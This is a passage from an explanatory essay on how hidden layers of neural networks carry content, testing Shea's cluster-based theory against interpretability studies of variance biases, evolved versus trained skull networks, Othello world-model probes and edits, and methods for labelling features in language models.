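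The natural fix is to apply the three tests to feature directions as well as clusters. In the simplified layer, every state with a positive value on the second unit has an odd sum and no state with a negative value does, so *odd* passes. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the real network uses both directions by changing the activity along each one, which flipped the matching output without changing the other. But to find a direction this way, a researcher must already suspect that the network computes the feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network's answers about the sum fell to chance, and restoring them took at least four directions.

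A network doesn't strictly need to represent information even as a simple direction in order to compute with it. Lampinen and colleagues compare hidden layers with homomorphic encryption, a method for calculating with encrypted data. Every intermediate result is encrypted and hard to read without the key, but the final answer is correct once decrypted. The method shows that such computation is possible, but it is too slow for many practical uses, so trained networks are unlikely to work this way.

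Part of the gap between the two features came from the order of learning. The network learned the single digit almost at once, and the gap narrowed when the researchers trained it on the odd sum first. The number of ways to compute a feature also mattered. A network can compute whether a sum is odd through various intermediate steps, and some of its activity may reflect those steps instead of the final result. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the odd sum first and also counted the variance explained by all 16 patterns of the four digits.

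They also found that features present in 10% of the training inputs explained less variance than features present in 50%. Part of this difference follows from how variance is calculated. A feature that is present in a proportion p of the inputs and moves the hidden state by a distance d explains a variance of p(1 − p)d². For the same distance, the rare feature explains 0.09/0.25, or 36%, as much variance as the common one.

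Simple features don't always dominate. In networks trained to name an object's colour, texture and shape, colour was the easiest to learn, but it explained the most variance in only one type of image network. In ResNets, shape explained the most. With some training methods, the odd sum had a slight advantage over the single digit.

These biases also affect similarity scores. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature scored as very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone. Networks trained on the same set of hard features scored as less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier features of the same input digits. Shea treats a close match as sufficient for shared content only when two networks also give the same outputs, so the first result isn't a counterexample to that claim. The second result shows that a low score is poor evidence that two networks have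 different contents.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The studies above all trained networks towards fixed targets. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared a network trained this way with one that had no fixed target, taken from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on their choices. Each image was the output of a small network that received the position of a pixel and returned its colour. One lineage produced a picture of a skull.

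Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layers and activation functions, initialized it with random weights, and trained it to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The two networks produce effectively identical pictures. To compare the hidden layers, the researchers displayed each unit's activity across all the pixels as an image.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and different units handled the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units produced disorderly, patchy images, and the symmetry appeared only at the output, after 12 layers. This kind of organisation has been called fractured, because it handles one regularity with several separate mechanisms, and entangled, because mechanisms that should be independent affect one another.

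A smaller example illustrates fracture. Suppose the output should be twice a pixel's distance from the midline, 2|x|. One network computes |x| in a single hidden unit and multiplies it by 2. Another has one unit for the right side, max(0, x), and one for the left, max(0, −x), and multiplies each by 2. Both output 1 at x = 0.5 and at x = −0.5. If we raise one outgoing weight from 2 to 3, the first network outputs 1.5 at both points, but the second outputs 1.5 at one and 1 at the other. Varying single weights had similar effects on the skulls. In the evolved network, varying some weights changed the height of the mouth or made one eye wink, while in the trained network it distorted the picture.

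Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network might look orderly in other coordinates, since an organised pattern can be spread over many units. They looked at directions of greatest variance instead of single units, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised. However, they analysed only three pictures in depth, and people had bred these by repeatedly choosing variations that appealed to them, which may itself favour networks in which small changes have orderly effects.

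Shea's rule can describe the difference between the two small networks. In the first, mirror-image pixels produce the same hidden state, so a cluster could represent *far from the midline*. In the second, they produce (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), so separate clusters could represent *far to the right* and *far to the left*. The skull networks could likewise have different contents despite having the same outputs.

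But the argument that clusters have content doesn't apply here. The training covered every pixel of the skull, so there were no new samples for the network to get right, and the first condition can't be met. Strictly, the trained network's hidden layer has no content, however well organised it is. Kumar and colleagues think good organisation helps when a network has to learn something further, such as another face. To account for this, the theory would have to count success on new tasks as well as on new samples.

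A fractured network is not necessarily worse at its original task. The second patch network is fractured in this sense, because it has separate clusters for a brighter left patch and a brighter right patch. But it gave the correct answer for the two grey patches, while the first network, which has a single cluster for mixed pairs, gave the wrong one.

The skull experiment also may not hold the task fixed. The trained network had one task, to reproduce the skull. People kept the evolved network's ancestors because they liked the other pictures those ancestors produced. On a theory that bases function on past selection, the two networks therefore have different task histories, even though they now compute the same thing. Their weights also changed in different ways, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the goals or the search method produced the orderly hidden layers.

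Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. They report that GPT-3 (2020) correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals, in all three trials of each. This suggests that its arithmetic depended on what it was counting, but an error in the output doesn't show how the hidden layers were organised. Kumar and colleagues accept that such errors can disappear as models grow, but argue that the fracture could remain. If so, correct answers from a current model wouldn't be evidence against their hypothesis, and testing it would require examining the hidden layers.

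## Interventions on hidden activity

Interventions test directly whether the rest of the network uses a hidden state, by changing the hidden activity and observing the output. The inputs that activate the state don't show this. The extra unit C in the patch network, for example, had no effect on the answers.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish four things people may mean when they call a state a representation. The state can carry information, the information can be useful for the system's goals, it can be in a format that later stages could easily use, and later stages can actually use it. For example, a rat's brain might carry detailed and readable information about the texture of a maze's walls that doesn't help it find the cheese. A state could also carry useful information in a readable format and still have no effect on behaviour. Probes can test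 for information and format, but only actual use concerns what the state causes.

### Removing a cluster

Researchers often study a network by deleting one hidden unit and seeing which answers go wrong. Shea thinks this is useful only when a cluster lines up with a unit, and proposes removing a cluster instead. To do this, the researcher subtracts from every hidden pattern the part that points in the cluster's direction. If u is a vector of length 1 pointing from the origin (where all units are off) towards the cluster's centre, the pattern h becomes h − (h · u)u. Shea predicts that the network will then do no better than chance on samples from that cluster, will stop generalising to new samples with the same property, and will do about as well as before on everything else.

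We can try this on the fruit network, whose output is high when people throw the skin away.

| Fruit | Original output | Citrus direction removed | Edible-skin direction removed | Edible-skin direction removed, measured from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Ripe banana | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Apple | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

As Shea predicts, when we remove the citrus direction, the network gets the lemon wrong and the other two right. Removing the edible-skin direction has the opposite of the predicted effect, because the network still gets the apple right but gets the lemon and the banana wrong. The edible-skin cluster is so close to the origin that there is little to remove from it, and the output weights respond to the direction towards it, along which A and B rise together. If we measure directions from the average of the eleven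 correctly classified patterns instead of from the origin, the prediction holds for this cluster too. To apply Shea's test, we therefore have to choose a starting point for the directions as well as a cluster.

Shea also makes a prediction about clusters whose positions are sums of several components. If a network treats some samples as hairy, docile pets, then removing the "docile" component should make it treat them like other hairy pets. This prediction is about directions, since it assumes that a researcher can separate a position into components and remove one. Researchers later edited hidden activity in a similar way in a network trained on a board game.

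### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc may change colour many times during a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move in a board game. They trained it only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or the board. The network has a vector of 512 numbers for each move in the list, and each of its eight layers adds something to that vector, partly by drawing on the vectors for earlier moves. The starting vectors for neighbouring squares were no more alike than those for distant ones.

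One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every game with one of Othello's four possible opening moves from the training set.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer of their own got as few as 1.7% wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that such a probe might compute the board itself, instead of reading one that the network had computed. But the same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained network, whose activity also depends on the moves, so the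 trained network must have computed much of the board.

### Editing the board

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in the hidden activity. They repeatedly nudged the 512 numbers for the latest move in the direction that raised the probe's probability for the new colour. They did this at five successive layers, because later layers would otherwise pick up information from before the edit.

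For a changed board with eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Each wrong choice therefore counts as two errors. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the changed board when the hidden activity was left unedited. After the edit they averaged 0.12, or about one wrong choice in every 17 cases.

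The researchers also tried boards that no legal game could reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards are a harder test because the network can't have learned a response to them in training. They also give a reason to think that the hidden states represent the board and not only the list of moves, which is all the network received. The edited activity has a clear meaning as a description of a board, but it is hard to say what it would mean about the list, since no legal list leads to that board.

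*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that the edits confirm a causal role for the board representation. The edits do show that later layers use the activity, and on the natural reading they also let us produce a misrepresentation deliberately. The hidden layer represents a disc as black when the moves have left it white, and the rest of the network responds correctly to a black disc. We wanted this kind of separation for the two grey patches, but an edit wouldn't settle that case, because putting the first patch network's hidden layer into the state (0.95, 0.05) makes it answer "differ" whether that state represents a difference or a total brightness near 1.

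Li and colleagues also edited the squares one at a time to see which ones affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. In a network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too. Strong players choose moves for reasons that involve much of the board, so predicting their moves takes more than knowing which moves are legal. The two networks had the same design and both predicted next moves, but they used the board differently because they had learned from different games.

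### Mine or yours

The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to read whether each disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Accuracy rose from at most 75.0% to 99.6%.

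Simple arithmetic shows how a linear probe could tell so well whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, and so badly whether it is black. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t = 1. If the hidden layer has one direction for m and another for t, black discs are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, for the same reason that a network without a hidden layer can't tell whether two patches differ. A probe with its own hidden layer can combine m and t. So the worry about such probes was probably half right, because the probe computed the colour itself, using the network's representation of whose disc it was.

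Nanda and colleagues could now edit the network's representation of the board by addition. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activity at each layer. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc, reachable board | 2.68 | 0.12 |
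| Li and colleagues: change a disc, unreachable board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the network, unlike a human player, alternates between the two sides. The rule that a legal move is an empty square next to a line of "your" pieces that ends in one of "mine" works for either player, whereas a rule about black and white would need two versions.

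A later check supports changing the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested a simple way to guess the board from the moves alone, which was to record who placed each disc and ignore all changes of colour. For black and white, this method gets 80% of the squares right, compared with 74% for the linear probe in Garg's comparison, so the probe's score was not evidence that the network tracks the changes. For "mine" and "yours", the simple method gets 81% and the linear probe 99%.

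The case is a good test for the view that only natural properties can be contents. "Mine" and "black" are each a disjunction when defined in terms of the other vocabulary, since "mine" means black on Black's turn or white on White's turn, and "black" means mine on Black's turn or yours on White's turn. *Green* and *grue* are related in the same way. The task, rather than anything about the discs themselves, makes the ownership terms more basic, because whether a move is legal depends on ownership in the same way whoever is to move. The inputs alone can't determine which of the two is the content, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other.

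Nanda and colleagues are more cautious, and warn against projecting our preconceptions onto a network. They imagine a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance, but the law of gravity uses the squared distance, so for a network that computes gravity, the square may be the more natural quantity and the representation a linear one. They suggest that what counts as natural may depend on the observer. That seems too pessimistic for cases like these two, where the task gives a reason to prefer one description.

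### How much of a board

Nanda and colleagues found that the network doesn't always follow the simplest account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which it first updates its board and then uses the board to predict legal moves. From about move 30, the correct moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. When few empty squares are left and most of them are legal moves, there may be shortcuts that don't need the whole board. The board still mattered at this stage, since the errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11 when the researchers edited positions after move 30. The network may have several ways of reaching the same prediction, so evidence that it uses a board doesn't rule out other methods.

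Other networks also seem to learn to represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. *MetaOthello* (2026) used networks trained on several versions of the rules at once, and linear probes could still decode "mine", "yours" and "empty" for each version.

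The best evidence against networks holding a full board comes from retraining. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and briefly trained networks on a few move lists with those labels. A network that relies on the board when learning something new should give the same label to any two lists that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, while one that started from random weights scored 0.708. The Othello-trained transformer was also worse at keeping different boards apart, scoring 0.624 against 0.843. Other types of network got better at treating the same board alike after training on Othello, but they too tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers retrained networks to output the board, the result was often wrong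 in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

This is compatible with the edits, which show that one network used information about the board to predict moves. The retraining shows that networks don't necessarily build on that information when they learn a new task. The retraining result also fits the idea that the task shapes the hidden layer, since predicting the next legal move doesn't require a network to distinguish two boards that allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues also cite work suggesting that the Othello network relies on a collection of separate rules of thumb. Those rules would describe how the network computes the board, and it could still represent a board if later layers use the result.

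*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier findings about a network trained on championship games. After two different openings that led to the same board, the network could accept a move in one case and reject it in the other. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones led it to produce mostly invalid games. Networks trained on random games didn't have this weakness. A network can do well on championship games by relying on the history of moves, because each board usually comes with a typical history, which isn't true of random games.

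### Feature directions in language models

Researchers could list the squares of a board in advance, but nobody can list everything that a language model might represent. One solution is to use a second network to find the feature directions. This second network has to allow for the possibility that a layer represents more properties than it has units.

Suppose a layer has two units but uses three feature directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Because these directions add up to zero, the state (−1, 1.74) can be read as 2d₂, with only the second feature present, or as d₁ + 3d₂ + d₃, with all three present. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find descriptions of the first kind. It learns to rebuild each hidden state x as a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with many more directions than the layer has units, under a constraint or penalty that keeps most of the strengths f at zero.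 In this example, setting each strength to max(0, x · d) gives 0, 2 and 0.

Sparse autoencoders don't rely on a researcher's guess about what to look for, but their training usually rewards accurate reconstruction of the hidden state, regardless of how the network uses it. Leaving out a property that hardly changes the hidden state adds little to the reconstruction error, even if the output depends on that property. An autoencoder could therefore miss a feature like the odd sum in the experiment with binary digits. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the Othello network in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features. They also tried eight types of autoencoder as part of a method for detecting illegal moves from jumps in hidden activity. Given one illegal and one legal move, the best type ranked the illegal one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 68% for the raw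 activity, but not every type was an improvement.

Researchers still probe for particular properties, and Garg's comparison with simple guesses is useful there too. In one published study, probes read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chatbot's activity with 94–98% accuracy. But a simple classifier using only short strings of text from the conversations scored 92–98%, so the probes' accuracy wasn't evidence of anything beyond the wording. In contrast, probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers, were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while the text classifier was at chance. As Garg notes, even a result like this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

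### Labels from the strongest inputs

To work out what a direction represents, researchers usually run a large collection of texts through the model, pick out those that activate the direction most strongly, and describe what they have in common. Often another language model writes the description. This method relies only on the inputs that activate the direction. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated a weakness of this approach in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by running different texts through the model.

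BERT is a language model whose final layer has 768 units. Researchers ran sentences from four datasets through it and looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that most strongly activated a given unit. For unit 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one Wikipedia dataset began with dates and reported historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each set seemed to have a clear theme, but the themes had nothing in common. The researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit among the units they examined.

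Random directions looked as meaningful as single units. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single units and in 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. So a clear theme among a direction's top sentences isn't evidence that the network uses that direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by clusters. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together in BERT's activation space, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to share a subject, even if the direction has no meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues call a concept "local" if its sentences form a cluster but there is no direction along which the concept becomes steadily more common. Nationality in Hinton's family-tree network probably did have such a direction.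 The BERT study also found some meaningful directions, along which the frequency of certain words rose or fell steadily in all four datasets.

Shea's rule avoids part of the problem because it counts only training samples. BERT learned from Wikipedia and novels, so the Quora questions would be irrelevant under his rule. But dates and pockets would still be competing labels for unit 221.

### Labels from effects on the output

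Researchers can also label a direction by what it makes the model produce. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that these labels may be more stable, since a neuron that makes a particular word more likely tends to do so in any context.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares descriptions based on a feature's inputs with descriptions based on its effects, using thousands of features from four language models. The input-based descriptions come from the texts that activate a feature most. The effect-based descriptions come from either the words that score highest when the feature's direction is multiplied by the model's output weights, or the words whose scores change most when the researchers turn the feature up.

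They tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers turned up the feature while the model was writing, then did the same with each of two random features. A language model then picked which of the three sets of text matched the description, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

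Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, and descriptions based on effects generally did better on the output test, by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. Some of this is expected, because a description that joins two others contains the information needed for each test. But for the Gemma-2 model, the combinations beat the best single method by 6–10% on both tests, so evidence about outputs also helped to predict which inputs would activate a feature.

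The texts that most activated one feature were about competition in business and finance, and turning the feature up made the model write about war. Together, these results suggest a label that neither suggests alone, which is that the feature promotes the idea of war in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

### What present effects leave out

A label based on both inputs and outputs closely resembles a two-factor theory, and it comes close to Harding's requirement that a model use the information a state carries. But a state's current effect is different from the task factor. Shea's rule gives the fruit network's clusters different contents depending on whether its trainer was interested in skins or in frost, even though any edit to the hidden layer would have the same effect on the output in both cases.

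Editing hidden activity also can't replace evidence about which inputs produce it. Removing the direction of the (0.9, 0.1) cluster makes both the fruit-sensitive and plate-sensitive networks get the lemon wrong, so the edit can't show which one responds to fruit.

Turning a feature up can also produce effects that played no part in training. In the first patch network, unit A cannot exceed 1, and within its normal range it is just as active for bright pairs as for mixed ones. Forcing it to 2 for a pair of bright patches raises the "differ" output from 0.05 to 0.99, which could lead us to mislabel the unit "differ". Training adjusted the network's weights to suit A's normal range, so the effect at 2 is a by-product. Gur-Arieh and colleagues limit this problem by controlling how far each intervention shifts the model's predictions, but even a small shift can be an effect that training never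 selected for.

Shea's lesion test is more closely tied to the task factor because it counts correct answers. To apply it to a language model, a researcher could remove a feature and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting its training text, and on which passages. That would connect the feature to something training rewarded. But it wouldn't show whether a feature that helps the model predict "blind" after "bats are" represents a fact about bats or about what people write.

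Current practice also differs from Shea in treating directions, rather than clusters, as the vehicles of content, and the argument for directions is stronger. Sixty of the squares on an Othello board can be empty, black or white, which allows more than 10²⁸ arrangements, although games can't reach all of them. The 20 million training games contain at most 1.2 billion positions, so most of the boards in new games are likely to be new to the network. A direction for each square can explain why the network still predicts the right moves, whereas a cluster for each whole board can't, because a new board is a new combination of familiar parts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and ownership as separate concepts that combine in each direction. That would give the network something like a subject and a predicate ("D4" and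 "is mine"), which Shea's clusters lack.

The three tests in Shea's rule carry over to such directions fairly well. Apart from the network's occasional errors, *D4 is mine* is true of the boards on which the matching direction is strongest and false of the others, and it is part of what makes some moves legal. The account of mistakes carries over less easily. Each square of the Othello board can be only one of "mine", "yours" or "empty", so we can take the strongest direction as what the network represents and check it against the board. Most features in a language model don't have mutually exclusive alternatives like these. When the "war" feature is active at a tenth of its usual strength in a report about fishing quotas, the method doesn't tell us whether the model is slightly misrepresenting the report or representing nothing about war.
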